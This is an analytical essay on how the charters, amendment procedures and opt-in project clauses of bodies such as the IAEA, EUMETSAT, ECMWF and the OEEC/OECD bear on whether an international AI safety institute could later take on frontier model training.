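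Seven years later, on 26 April 1986, the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and the world did not learn of it for two days. Experts drafted both conventions in July and August, and the General Conference approved them in September. The one on notification entered into force on 27 October, and the other in February 1987. Governments had become far more frightened over those seven years, though Eklund's ideas had not changed much.

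The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget for 1987 and 1988* (1986) records that the Board limited the additional safety work for 1987 to $2.03 million. That was about 1.4 per cent of the agency's regular budget for the year. In 1996 the agency spent about $21 million of its regular budget on nuclear safety and radioactive waste, a quarter of what it spent on safeguards. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which placed binding duties on states, entered into force that year. The agency serves as its secretariat but, as Hibbs notes, has no authority under it to make rules or verify compliance.

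After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the agency's staff proposed that states commit to hosting safety reviews. Powerful states defeated the proposal, according to Hibbs. The campaign group WISE International reported that the agency's budget then rose by only 2.1 per cent plus inflation. Hibbs argues that the Chernobyl disaster was so large that it deprived the Soviet Union of political leverage, whereas governments could resist more effectively after the American and Japanese accidents. If he is right, the size of a disaster and the standing of the country where it happens may matter more to an agency's growth than the wording of its safety clause.

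### Nuclear security, which the statute leaves out

Nuclear security means protecting nuclear and radioactive material from thieves and saboteurs. Hibbs finds that the IAEA's statute gives it no mandate for this work. The work began in the 1970s, when the agency realised that material under safeguards also needed physical protection, and states concluded a convention on physical protection in 1980. Smuggling after the collapse of the Soviet Union and the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave governments further reasons to support the work. The agency now sends review missions, keeps databases, trains staff and issues guidance.

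"No mandate" is perhaps a little strong. A lawyer could defend the programme as an implied power, or on the ground that advice on guarding a power plant is surely a service useful in the practical application of atomic energy. Article IX does not help that defence, because it requires the agency to guard only material in its own possession.

The nuclear security programme's lack of an express mandate has probably affected its budget more than its legality. At one stage the programme got 95 per cent of its money from voluntary contributions, according to World Nuclear News' *Bumpy road to budget deal*. Western governments then moved part of the cost into the regular budget, which disappointed developing countries that wanted more technical cooperation instead. In June 2009 the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Board that staffing and funding for security were "highly inadequate",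 Pressenza reported. He sought an 11 per cent increase in the agency's whole budget for 2010. The Board approved 5.4 per cent, half of it for inflation, which brought the total to $453 million, according to Crail's *IAEA Budget Gets Modest Boost* (2009).

An AI institute could start training models in much the same way. A few rich members would offer to pay for a first project, and the others would have little reason to object as long as it cost them nothing. By the time anyone asked for money from the common budget, the institute would already have a team and a precedent for training models. Founders who want to prevent this would need rules on both voluntary contributions and functions.

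### One body as promoter and inspector

The agency's objectives include spreading the benefits of atomic energy, and its best-known job is to check that states do not misuse it. Critics say these roles conflict, because an agency that wants nuclear power to succeed has a motive to overlook its dangers. The political scientist J.G. Stoessinger wrote of a "formidable dilemma" as early as 1958. Fischer gives the critics some evidence, perhaps unintentionally, when he recalls that in the early days the agency's own safety staff would "extol the safety and environmental advantages of nuclear power".

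Fischer nevertheless calls the conflict largely false. Countries that want reactors from abroad have to accept safeguards, and a serious accident anywhere hurts the whole industry, so anyone promoting nuclear power has good reason to want strict inspections. Most of what people call promotion also has little to do with nuclear power. In 1996 the agency spent about $8 million of its regular budget on nuclear power and comparing it with other energy sources, against $31 million on isotopes, radiation and research reactors. Fischer blames weak inspections on governments, which did not want intensive inspections of their own plants, and says the staff would gladly have gone further.

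Hibbs also describes a seminar the agency held in 2006 for countries new to nuclear power. The head of an East African delegation arrived hoping to have a first plant in ten years and left thinking it would take thirty. This is only one anecdote, and Fischer had spent most of his career at the agency, which published his book. Still, Hibbs and Fischer make a reasonable case that the inspectors were not lenient.

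The two roles do conflict over money. Members tied the growth of safeguards to the growth of technical cooperation, so a government that cares little about inspections can hold up their funding until it gets more assistance. Fischer answers that the agency must accept this conflict to have its members' consent. An agency that only inspected would look to many developing countries like a tool of the nuclear powers, which keep their own weapons while denying them to everyone else.

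An AI institute that trained frontier models would have a harder problem than the IAEA, which never sold reactors in competition with the firms whose plants it inspected. A company might hesitate to show an unreleased model to evaluators whose colleagues were building a competing model. The institute would also have to judge its own models. The IAEA's founders foresaw this difficulty, and Article XII requires the agency's inspectors to examine its own operations as well as those of states. But the inspectors report to the director general, who also runs the agency's operations, and the agency has run too few large ones to test the arrangement.

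### How far the comparison goes

Founders who want an institute to be able to take on new functions could borrow the statute's general power to do useful work and its clause that lets the body accept tasks under other agreements. If the institute's charter let it carry out "functions that members assign to it under any other agreement", a group of states could later sign a treaty on joint AI development and assign the work to the institute. Founders who want to keep the institute out of development should read such a clause, which is easy to overlook, as carefully as the list of functions.

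The IAEA is much weaker evidence on whether a body that tests a technology will later build it. The agency has never built reactors at scale, and weapons were outside its purpose from the start. It developed in the opposite direction, becoming mainly an inspector and adviser when its founders had expected a supplier of nuclear material. It had a clause wide enough to cover running a reactor and was even offered one, but members showed little interest. A frontier model would also be a far bigger commitment than a laboratory at Seibersdorf. One large training run could use up much of $453 million, the agency's entire budget for 2010.

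The other difference is consent. Safeguards bind states because they have agreed to them, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the NPT. AI institutes similarly depend on companies for access when they test models, though a treaty might one day make that access compulsory. Most of the proposals that failed at the IAEA would have imposed new obligations on states inside their own borders, either to follow a code or to admit a review team. An institute that trained its own model would need money, staff and compute, but it would not have to inspect anyone. Governments that blocked compulsory safety reviews for decades might therefore object much less to a training project.

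## Amendment rules and how long they take

The IAEA's members could leave the agency's functions unchanged because Article III already covered most of what they wanted to do. If an AI safety institute's charter lists only testing, or forbids training outright, its members might have to amend it before they could train a frontier model. Some amendments fail because governments disagree, and some take most of a decade even when every member wants them.

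### From proposal to entry into force

A treaty amendment goes through four stages: proposal, adoption, national ratification and entry into force. Hardly anyone can block an amendment at the proposal stage. Any member of the IAEA may propose one, and the director general must send the text to the other members at least ninety days before the General Conference considers it. The notice period is three months at EUMETSAT, which runs Europe's weather satellites, and at ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre.

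Members' delegates vote on whether to adopt an amendment. At the IAEA, the Board first comments on the text, then two-thirds of those present and voting must approve it, so just over a third can block it. EUMETSAT's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organisation* (2017) requires approval by two-thirds of its council, as does ECMWF's *Amended Convention establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2011).

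The delegates' votes do not yet bind their states. In many countries, parliament has to approve the text first, and sometimes regional parliaments do too. For one ECMWF amendment, the approving act dates from June 2008 but Belgium did not ratify until July 2009, according to the Flanders Department of Foreign Affairs' *Amending Protocol to the Convention establishing the European Centre*. An amendment can stall at this stage even if nobody opposes it, because a minister may never find parliamentary time for it.

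An amendment takes effect once enough states have sent formal acceptances to the depositary, the government or official who keeps the treaty. At the IAEA, two-thirds of all members must accept an amendment, which then binds every member, including those that voted against it. A member unwilling to accept the change may withdraw. Amendments at EUMETSAT and ECMWF must be accepted by every member and take effect thirty days after the last acceptance.

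Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement is required for a change. If all members must accept an amendment, every member state is a veto player, and so is every parliament whose approval its government needs. Under a two-thirds rule, no single state is a veto player, but a group of more than a third of the members can block an amendment.

A party with a veto can also use it to bargain. By April 1991, 15 of EUMETSAT's 16 members had agreed to pay for two new satellite programmes in proportion to their national products. The programmes needed unanimous approval, and the Netherlands had not accepted that scale of contributions. In EUMETSAT's *Resolutions 1991* (2011), the members urge the Dutch to reconsider "with the utmost dispatch" and warn of rising costs and a crisis in the organisation. By June they were treating the larger programme as adopted.

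### Ten members and two voting rules

Suppose that an institute has ten members, and that each will accept an amendment with a probability of 0.8, whatever the others do. If all ten must accept, the amendment succeeds with a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. If seven are enough, one adds up the chances of exactly seven, eight, nine and ten acceptances:

0.201 + 0.302 + 0.268 + 0.107 = 0.879

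If only seven of the ten members must accept, the same amendment has an 88 per cent chance of passing. If each member's probability of accepting rises to 0.95, the amendment passes about 60 per cent of the time under unanimity and 99.9 per cent under the seven-member rule. Unanimity therefore makes even a popular change hard to pass. For an amendment to have a 90 per cent chance under unanimity, each of the ten members would need a probability of about 0.99. Unanimity is harder to reach in larger bodies. With 17 members, as EUMETSAT had by 2000, a probability of 0.95 each gives only a 42 per cent chance.

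Governments watch one another, and this can change the figures a great deal. If all ten members always decided alike, an amendment would pass under either rule 80 per cent of the time. If they acted as two blocs of five, and each bloc had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, it would pass under either rule 64 per cent of the time, because seven acceptances would require both blocs. Blocs therefore make unanimity easier to reach, and a seven-member majority harder, than if members decided independently. An AI institute could easily have blocs, such as states that are home to frontier companies and states that are not.

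The IAEA's regional groups behave somewhat like this. When the IAEA Board debated its own membership in 1999, Morocco's governor said the main difficulty was that Eastern Europe and Latin America both claimed a one-third share in one of the seats. Argentina's governor replied that virtually every group had a legitimate claim. A government in such a dispute is likely to consider how its region would fare before it decides.

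Negotiators also tie proposals together. Members of the Common Fund for Commodities, an intergovernmental body that finances commodity projects, negotiated changes to its charter on the principle that nothing was agreed until everything was (Common Fund for Commodities, 2026). A state may therefore accept a clause it dislikes, or reject one it likes, because of the rest of the package. A shared scare, such as a serious AI accident, could also change ten governments' minds in the same week.

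### Four amendments and their delays

| Amendment | Main change | Acceptances needed | Adopted | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute, Article VI | Board grows from 35 to 43 seats | Two-thirds of all members: 120 in 2025 | 1 October 1999 | No: 70 acceptances by May 2026 | Over 27 years so far |
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | Duties extend beyond international transport | Two-thirds of the parties | July 2005 | 8 May 2016 | 10 years 10 months |
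| EUMETSAT convention | Climate monitoring and optional programmes | All members | June 1991 | 19 November 2000 | 9 years 5 months |
| ECMWF convention | Earth-system monitoring, optional programmes, new members | All members | 22 April 2005 | 6 June 2010 | 5 years 1 month |

The number of acceptances the IAEA's 1999 amendment needs has risen as the agency has gained members. The IAEA (2019) counted 62 acceptances when 114 were needed. Two years later the count was still 62, but new members had raised the requirement to 116 (IAEA, 2021). By July 2025 the amendment had 68 of the 120 acceptances it needed, and the IAEA was expecting a 181st member, which would raise the requirement to 121 (*Amendment to Article VI of the Statute*, IAEA, 2025). Niger and Senegal have since brought the total to 70 (*Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*, Dutch Treaty Database).

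Eight states have accepted the amendment since the 2019 count, while the number needed for two-thirds has risen by six or seven. At that rate of acceptance, the amendment would not reach two-thirds until the late 2060s, even if no more states joined the agency. Of the 70 acceptances, 41 had arrived by the end of 2004. The United States, which is the depositary for acceptances, has not accepted the amendment, and neither have Russia, China or India.

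Reaching two-thirds would not be enough, because the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (1999) also requires the Board and the General Conference to approve a list that puts every member in a region, each by 90 per cent of those voting. If all 35 governors voted, four could block the list. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023) reported that Kazakhstan had counted 17 members in no regional group.

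Inattention, as well as the quarrel over seats, probably explains a good part of the delay. On the same day in 1999, the General Conference also approved a change from one-year to two-year budgets. Few governments are likely to feel strongly about the length of a budget cycle, yet the IAEA lists that amendment as not in force either.

An urgent subject does not guarantee a fast amendment. The physical protection convention dealt mainly with nuclear material in international transport, and in 1999 several countries complained that it was not comprehensive, according to EU Monitor. By the time the parties adopted an amendment in 2005, the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made nuclear terrorism a major concern for many of them. The amendment still did not enter into force until May 2016, according to the Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *IAEA Chief Lauds CPPNM Amendment Entry Into Force*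 (2016).

The EUMETSAT and ECMWF amendments are closer to what an AI institute would face, because both added to the organisation's tasks. EUMETSAT's founders set it up to run weather satellites, but as concern about global warming grew, its members wanted it to monitor the climate too. They agreed on an amendment in 1991. Finland deposited its acceptance in November 1992, according to Finlex's *Republikens presidents förordning om ikraftträdande av ändringarna av konventionen* (2001), and then waited eight years for the remaining members. The Irish Times' *Convention keeps up with changing times* reports that Ireland ratified in 1996 and Greece, the last, in October 2000.

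In July 1998, without waiting for Greece, EUMETSAT's members passed a resolution on funding a climate monitoring facility (*Resolutions 1998*, 2011). They may have thought that the old convention already covered the work, since weather satellites collect much of the relevant data. Opponents of AI development therefore cannot count on a slow amendment to delay the activity it is supposed to authorise, especially when every government favours that activity.

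ECMWF's council adopted its amendment unanimously, according to ECMWF's *Convention and Protocol*. *Amendments to the ECMWF Convention entered into force* (2010), from the Dutch weather service KNMI, explains that the old convention limited membership to 18 states and that others were waiting to join. The acceptance dates in the UK Parliament's *Amended Convention establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* show how long the unanimity rule delayed the amendment. Finland accepted within three months, and 12 of the 18 members, or two-thirds, had accepted by 29 January 2008. But Portugal accepted only in October 2009, and Austria, which is missing from the list, presumably accepted even later. A two-thirds rule would have brought the amendment into force more than two years earlier.

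These are only four cases, and CERN's 1971 amendment took about three years although every member had to accept it. Ministers would give an amendment on frontier AI more attention than one on weather satellites, and that might speed it up. But it would also have opponents, whereas the delegates who adopted ECMWF's text all voted for it.

### Faster procedures and what they cost

States have devised several ways to shorten the wait, mostly by giving parliaments less say. One is provisional application, in which members follow an amendment before ratifying it. EUMETSAT tried this in November 1991. Eleven delegations were in favour, five of them subject to confirmation from home, but provisional application needed unanimity, so the council could only invite the others to agree at its next meeting. If it had succeeded, any state could have ended the arrangement by announcing that it would not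 ratify. An AI institute using provisional application would hire staff and sign contracts for compute before parliaments had voted, and would have to undo those commitments if a parliament later voted no.

At the same meeting, EUMETSAT's council made another change to its charter in a single vote. It extended the preparatory work on a new generation of satellites and raised the budget from 4 to 5.6 million ECU, the forerunner of the euro. Annexes to the convention described each programme and its budget, and the council could amend them by unanimous vote without ratification. Any government could still block a change, but its parliament could not. Founders who want even less delay can let a council amend an annex by majority, though this binds governments that voted against the change.

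Article XX of the IAEA's statute lists the materials that count as "special fissionable material" and lets the Board add others. An institute's charter could give its council similar power over the meaning of "frontier model", which would keep a limit on training up to date as methods improve. But the council could then also weaken a prohibition without amending the article that contains it. Opponents of development would therefore probably want the treaty to define the term, or to require a very high majority to change the definition.

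Tacit acceptance goes further by counting silence as consent. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, uses it for technical rules. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, amendments needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and so few parties accepted them that governments wrote a new convention in 1974. Now the agency's safety committee, or a conference of the parties, adopts a change to the technical rules and sets a deadline for objections. The change takes effect unless the objectors make up more than a third of the parties or own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A state that objects can stay out even if the change takes effect for others.

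Tacit acceptance is much faster than explicit acceptance. Governments adopted security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, in response to the September 11 attacks, and the rules entered into force less than 19 months later, in July 2004. The faster procedure gives parliaments less control, because a legislature that wants to stop a change has to notice it and persuade its government to object before the deadline. Governments have accepted this for rules on lifeboats and fire doors, but they kept explicit acceptance for the main articles of the convention. A decision to train frontier models is much more like a change to the main articles than a change to the fire-door rules, although tacit acceptance might suit the security standards for a project that members had already approved. If its largest members insisted on more weight, an AI institute could also count objections by share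 of compute, as the shipping agency does by tonnage.

States can also agree that an amendment binds only those who accept it. The amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material took effect once two-thirds of the parties had ratified it, but only among those parties, and the others could join later. No parliament is bound without its consent. This approach is harder to apply to a single institute. States can protect nuclear material to different standards at home, but an institute has one director, one reputation and perhaps one computing cluster. If seven of its ten members accepted an amendment allowing it to train frontier models, the other three could refuse to pay for the training, but they would still belong to an organisation that does it and might share its liability if a model did harm.

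### Amendment at the pace of AI

Five or nine years is a long time in AI. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so a capability that only a few companies had controlled was available to anyone with enough hardware about half a year later. ECMWF's amendment took 61 months, long enough for this to happen roughly nine to fifteen times in succession. The comparison covers only one field, and it measures how fast capabilities spread, which is not quite the same as how fast the frontier moves. But even if it were wrong by a factor of three, the models an amendment was written for would be out of use by the time governments ratified it.

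If an institute's members adopted an amendment in December 2026, it would enter into force in January 2032 at ECMWF's pace and in May 2036 at EUMETSAT's. A large training run takes weeks or months. The amendment would have to avoid specifying a model size or an amount of compute, because either might be trivial by the time the last parliament voted.

Governments can act faster in an emergency. The convention on reporting nuclear accidents took effect six months after the Chernobyl disaster, but it was a new treaty that needed only three states to begin. Members of an AI institute could also leave its charter unchanged and sign a separate treaty on joint development, or replace the charter, as the members of the OEEC did. An institute set up by a minister's decision or an EU regulation does not need national ratification.

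Those who want the institute to be able to train models later would be unwise to accept a testing-only charter on the promise of an amendment. Under a unanimity rule, they would need approval from every member's government and parliament, and a single reluctant member could demand concessions in return for its consent. They would do better to ask for a council vote, an annex or an enabling clause at the start, while they still have bargaining power.

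A unanimity rule helps those who want to keep the institute out of development if the charter already prohibits it. If the founders leave the mandate broad and a majority later starts a training run, the rule protects that majority, because opponents could add the prohibition they failed to get at the founding only if every member accepted it, including the states paying for the run.

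## How the OEEC added projects and then became the OECD

European governments twice gave the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) new work without amending its charter article by article. In 1957 they created a nuclear agency in which some members could build reactors together while others stayed out. In 1960 they signed a new treaty that turned the OEEC into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with the United States and Canada as members. Supporters of joint AI development could cite either episode, but the nuclear agency is a much better precedent because its members did build machines.

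### The 1948 convention

Sixteen European governments and the commanders of the western occupation zones in Germany signed the OEEC's convention in Paris on 16 April 1948. They wanted a body to plan Europe's recovery and make good use of American aid under the Marshall Plan. The convention applied provisionally from that day and entered into force in July, after six ratifications.

The *Convention for European Economic Co-operation*, printed by the United Nations in 1973, combines an open list of functions with a closed membership. Article 11 sets the aim of "a sound European economy", and Article 12 lists four functions, most of them to do with the recovery programme. A clause after the list allows for more: "The Organisation may also assume such other functions as may be agreed." Under Article 14, all members had to agree on a decision, but a member could declare itself not interested in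 the subject and abstain, in which case the decision bound only the others. The Council could therefore add a function at an ordinary meeting if no member objected.

Article 25 allowed only European countries to join the OEEC, so the United States could not become a member even though it was paying for much of Europe's recovery. *Avis présenté au nom de la Commission des Affaires économiques*, by the French senator Raymond Brun (1961), notes that the United States and Canada had been associates since June 1950.

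The convention has no amendment clause, so in general all the parties have to agree to change it. A member that disliked the organisation's direction could leave on twelve months' notice.

### A nuclear agency with an opt-in clause

In July 1956 the OEEC's Council told a steering committee to draft a statute for a nuclear agency. The Council adopted the statute on 20 December 1957. Because this was a Council decision and not a treaty, it took effect six weeks later, on 1 February 1958.

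In the preamble to its decision, the OEEC Council referred "in particular" to Articles 13, 15 and 19, which let it take decisions, set up "technical committees or other bodies" and fill these with the members most concerned. It did not cite the enabling clause in Article 12, which would have been an obvious legal basis. The Council may have thought the clause unnecessary, since a reliable energy supply is arguably part of a sound economy.

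A power to create subsidiary bodies can evidently allow much of what an enabling clause would. Founders who leave the enabling clause out of an AI institute's charter, but let its council set up "other bodies", may have ruled out less than they think. Article 15 covered only bodies that the OEEC's functions required, so what an institute could do under a similar clause would depend largely on its own functions. An institute whose only function is evaluation could open a testing laboratory, but would struggle to justify a frontier training run.

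The statute's main device is the opt-in project, which some members carry out and pay for within an organisation while the others stay out. The Council and its successor have amended the text several times. In the version that the Nuclear Energy Agency (1995) publishes, Article 5 requires the agency to promote "joint undertakings" and to seek as many participants as possible. Countries that want to start one can prepare it inside the organisation at their own expense, even if other members object. They report to the agency's steering committee and then make their own agreement on funding and control. A restricted committee of participants only can oversee the project. Countries that do not contribute to a special budget item abstain when the Council votes on it.

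This arrangement requires members to use their veto earlier. Any OEEC member could have blocked the agency in December 1957, but once the clause was in place, members outside a group could not stop that group from preparing a project. Similarly, a government that opposes joint AI development would have to object when the council considers an opt-in clause, because it may be too late once a group proposes a training run.

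In return, the statute gives outsiders some protection, in that the agreement for each undertaking should let other countries join later or benefit from the results. For a reactor, that might mean a seat on the board or a set of technical reports. For a frontier model, "results" could mean the weights, and participants who had paid for the training would be unlikely to promise those to a member that had declined to join and later changed its mind. They might offer use of the model, or only the safety findings. Founders who borrow the clause should specify which of these outsiders would get.

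Article 6 requires a system of control to ensure that joint undertakings serve "solely" peaceful purposes. The agency can inspect a country's other nuclear work only if that country asks. States might likewise accept inspection of a joint AI project even if they would refuse it for their own laboratories.

### Halden, Dragon and Eurochemic

The agency used the term "joint undertaking" for three early projects that differed a good deal in law. (The European Union uses the same term for bodies of its own.)

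Halden was a boiling water reactor in Norway. Seven countries signed the founding agreement in 1958, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency (2008), and the partners renewed it every three years. A Norwegian research institute, now called IFE, ran the reactor, and the partners shared the cost of a research programme on it without forming a company. Norway paid about 35 per cent according to IFE's *The Halden Reactor Project*, or about 30 per cent according to World Nuclear News' *Norwegian, Belgian research centres enhance cooperation*. By 2008, 130 organisations from 17 countries were using the project to study how fuel and reactor parts behave under stress. The reactor closed for good in June 2018.

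Dragon, at Winfrith in the south of England, was an experimental high-temperature reactor cooled by helium. Twelve countries took part, but the agreement had only seven signatories because some countries joined through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The UK Atomic Energy Authority ran the reactor. The partners had planned a $30 million project (about £11 million at the time), according to an American document in the archive of the rights group ICAAD. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Dragon Project* gives a final budget of £47.3 million, but this covers 17 years, five extensions and a period of high inflation, so most of the difference may not be an overrun. The reactor worked well from 1966 to 1975, and the agency considers that it showed the design's advantages could be achieved in principle.

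The project closed because Britain lost interest. In 1974 the British government decided to concentrate on other types of reactor, and the following year it declined a five-year extension. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, defended the decision in a letter to a committee of the European Parliament that had protested, which Hansard (1976) printed. He wrote that Britain, the largest contributor, had offered to keep paying its share until the end of 1976 while the others looked for new money, but that none of them would pay substantially more. Benn was answering a protest, so he had reason to blame the partners, but nobody replaced the British money.

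Eurochemic was a plant at Mol in Belgium for reprocessing, the chemical separation of uranium and plutonium from spent fuel. Unlike the other two projects, it had its own legal personality, as a joint stock company in which both governments and firms could hold shares. Twelve countries founded it and Spain joined in 1959, according to Eurochemic's website, but Britain did not take part. The governments signed its convention on the same day the Council created the nuclear agency. Because the convention was a treaty that needed ratification, it entered into force only on 27 July 1959, according to the company's report in the Laka Foundation's collection.

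The shareholders had hoped that Eurochemic would become the nucleus of a European reprocessing industry. The plant ran from 1966 to 1974, training many specialists and spreading the technology among the members. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996) attributes the company's failure to reach its aim to the plant's small size and competition from national plants. Belgium gradually took over the site, and the partners spent another ten years managing the waste. The Netherlands left in 1975 and Turkey in 1980.

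Supporters of joint AI development should be more worried by the history of these projects than encouraged by the opt-in clause. A joint training project would probably depend on one host, as Dragon did, and on that host's continued interest. Members with their own frontier companies might compete with it, as the national plants competed with Eurochemic. Opponents could add that Eurochemic taught its members to separate plutonium, and that a joint AI project would likewise train people who could then build frontier models at home.

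Halden lasted far longer than the other two and is the closest to what AI safety institutes do now. It was a shared place to test things that mattered to both companies and regulators, and it never had to become the core of an industry. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's own history, the agency stopped launching joint projects in the late 1960s, as nuclear energy moved from experiment to commercial development. By the early 1970s it was working mainly on coordination, health, safety and regulation. States that began training frontier models together today would be starting after companies had built a large industry, roughly the point at which the nuclear agency stopped launching joint projects. They would need a reason that the market does not supply, and safety might be one.

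### The International Energy Agency

The OECD's members later used an opt-in arrangement to prepare for oil emergencies, which demanded more of them than research did. After the oil embargo of October 1973, the United States wanted the main oil-importing countries to hold emergency stocks and share supplies in a crisis. France disliked the idea of a bloc of consumers facing the producers. On 15 November 1974 the OECD's Council created the International Energy Agency within the organisation, with Finland, France and Greece abstaining. Three days later sixteen countries signed a separate treaty setting out their duties and applied it provisionally at once.

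The OECD's convention normally requires every member to agree, but the sixteen wrote different voting rules into their treaty, giving more votes to countries that used more oil. France joined in 1992. By abstaining earlier, it had lost influence over the early rules but had not stopped the other countries from going ahead.

It is encouraging for an AI institute that a group within a larger organisation can take on serious obligations within about a year of a shock. But each of the sixteen governments urgently needed oil and could not meet that need alone, and it is not obvious that many governments feel the same need for a public frontier model.

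### From summit to new treaty

By 1959 the OEEC had largely finished its original work, and its members had split over trade. Six belonged to the new Common Market, and seven others, led by Britain, were forming a rival free trade association. The United States feared that the quarrel would divide its allies and lead to discrimination against American goods. It also wanted Europeans to give more aid to poor countries.

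Douglas Dillon, the American under secretary of state, toured European capitals that December. French officials warned him that the OEEC rested on a treaty, which would take a very long time to change. Dillon told Maurice Couve de Murville, the French foreign minister, that governments should decide to reorganise the OEEC and then give the work to a small committee of their own representatives, rather than let the organisation reorganise itself. Couve de Murville agreed, and complained that the OEEC had up to a thousand staff and a habit of opposing the Common Market. Dillon also reported that the British had "more or less" run the organisation and were prepared to give up that role if the Americans joined. CVCE's *Memorandum of Conversation between France and the United States* (2012) reproduces the American record.

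On 21 December 1959 the leaders of the United States, Britain, France and West Germany called for closer economic cooperation in a communiqué. Thirteen governments and the Common Market's commission met in Paris on 12 and 13 January 1960 and agreed on a procedure, according to the US Department of State's *Editorial Note*. The next day the eighteen OEEC members, the United States and Canada appointed four experts, one each from the United States, Britain, France and Greece. The experts heard all twenty governments and published a report in April, which recommended a new organisation with the United States and Canada as full members. Officials began drafting the convention in May, ministers approved an outline in July, and a preparatory committee finished the text in the autumn. All twenty governments signed it on 14 December 1960.

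They had also written a ratification clause that kept slow parliaments from holding up the rest. Article 14 of the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) said the convention would take effect on 30 September 1961 if at least fifteen of the twenty signatories had ratified it, or earlier if all twenty had. If the United States and Canada were among the fifteen, only thirteen of the eighteen OEEC members had to ratify. In a separate protocol, all eighteen agreed that the 1948 convention would lapse for all of them on the same day. A signatory that had not yet ratified could take part on agreed terms.

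The OECD came into being on 30 September 1961, 21 months after the summit and less than ten months after the signing. Italy, the last signatory to ratify, did so in March 1962. ECMWF's amendment, which all members had to ratify before it could take effect, took 61 months.

An AI institute's members could replace a testing-only charter in the same way, and supporters of development can fairly point to how quickly the OEEC was converted. But every OEEC government had to sign the protocol, and they all did because they wanted the United States to join. A proposal to train frontier models would probably divide an institute's members from the start. A government that refused to sign would have strong but not absolute leverage, because the others could give notice, leave, and found a new body without it.

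### What survived the change

Under Article 15 of the OECD convention, the OEEC's legal personality, meaning its capacity to own property, sign contracts and go to court, continued in the OECD. The OECD could therefore keep the OEEC's premises and contracts without transferring them one by one. But the OEEC's decisions, recommendations and resolutions would lapse unless the OECD's Council approved them again.

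The governments promised in a memorandum to vote for whichever OEEC acts the preparatory committee recommended. The United States and Canada could refuse any of these acts by giving notice within ten days of depositing their ratifications. A country that did so would abstain, and the act would bind only the other members. The nuclear agency's statute was one of the acts that remained in force, because the OECD's Council approved it on the day the convention took effect.

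This arrangement poses a risk for opponents of AI development. Suppose an institute's treaty has no provision on training models, but its council has adopted a resolution against it. If the members replaced the treaty on the OECD's terms, the staff, premises and any compute contracts would pass to the new body, but the resolution would lapse unless the new council adopted it again. If that council required unanimity, one member could block it. A prohibition in the old treaty would also lapse unless the negotiators copied it into the new one.

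### The price of American membership

| | OEEC convention, 1948 | OECD convention, 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A sound European economy | Growth and stability among members, development in poorer countries, and world trade |
| New work | Other functions "as may be agreed" | "Agreed projects", and new bodies that serve the aims |
| Decisions | All members agree, but a member can abstain if not interested | All members agree, but an abstaining member is free of the decision, and each member's constitutional procedures come first |
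| Trade barriers | Members cooperate to relax restrictions, with the object of abolishing them | Members "pursue their efforts" to reduce or abolish obstacles |
| Who may join | European countries, with the Council's assent | Any government, by unanimous invitation |
| Amendment clause | None | None |

In *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development* (1961), the US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations compared the two texts and found the new aims broader but the obligations "fewer and considerably less demanding". The OECD kept none of the OEEC's code of trade liberalisation, which had made members remove quotas on one another's goods. The committee called this a concession to the United States that was painful for some members.

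Sweden and Switzerland had been among the smaller countries that resisted. *Organization for European Economic Cooperation* (1960), a note in the journal *International Organization*, reported that in July 1960 the negotiators offered them a committee that could examine trade questions. Dillon told the ministers that only Congress could regulate American trade, and that it had refused three times in ten years to approve rules of this kind and would refuse again. The United States also declined to commit firmly to coordinating its economic policy with the other members. The compromise was that members would avoid policies that might endanger other economies and would act together "where appropriate".

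Dillon later told the Senate committee that the paragraph on constitutional procedures was there to reassure Congress. The committee backed the convention 16 to 0, but asked the Senate to state that the convention gave the president no new powers.

The Europeans had anticipated this. In February 1960, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Herter to President Eisenhower* reported that their only major concern was that the Americans might be proposing "a relatively weak organization". The American negotiators had at first wanted a body that could only make recommendations, but they eventually agreed that it could also make decisions.

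The loss was smaller than it might seem. Herter pointed out that OEEC members had always had ways to avoid being bound by decisions, including the unanimity rule and the right to declare themselves not interested. The trade code had also largely achieved its purpose. By 1955 it required members to free 90 per cent of private imports from quotas. Brun wrote that by 1961 the liberalisation of industrial imports was practically complete, though farm goods lagged well behind. So the Europeans no longer needed some of the rules they gave up to secure American membership. Giving up rules might do more harm to members of an AI institute, because rules on testing and access to models would probably matter more as models improved.

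American officials also wanted a loose text so that the organisation could adjust as its members' problems changed. On 1 March 1960 they told the Group of Four that the convention should be "as simple, general and flexible as possible", in a memorandum included in the US Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission at the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*. This gives some support to the case for an open charter. But in the same memorandum the Americans said they could not join in any decision that would commit the United States on a matter for Congress. They wanted flexibility about subjects and strict limits on obligations. A broad statement of purpose is easier to sign when the organisation cannot force its members to act on it.

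### What the new treaty was needed for

The OEEC's history only partly supports the claim that a modest organisation can grow into a more ambitious one later. Its conversion is sometimes taken as proof of this, which would mean that founders of an AI safety institute need not argue now about whether it should develop AI.

The OEEC could take on new projects without a new treaty. Its enabling clause was already broad, and the Council had taken up nuclear energy without citing the clause. Aid to Asia and Africa fit less easily under the aim of a sound European economy, but governments began this work without waiting for a new charter. In January 1960, eight governments and the Common Market's commission agreed to form an aid group. The group operated informally that year, with Japan taking part, and the OECD absorbed it in 1961.

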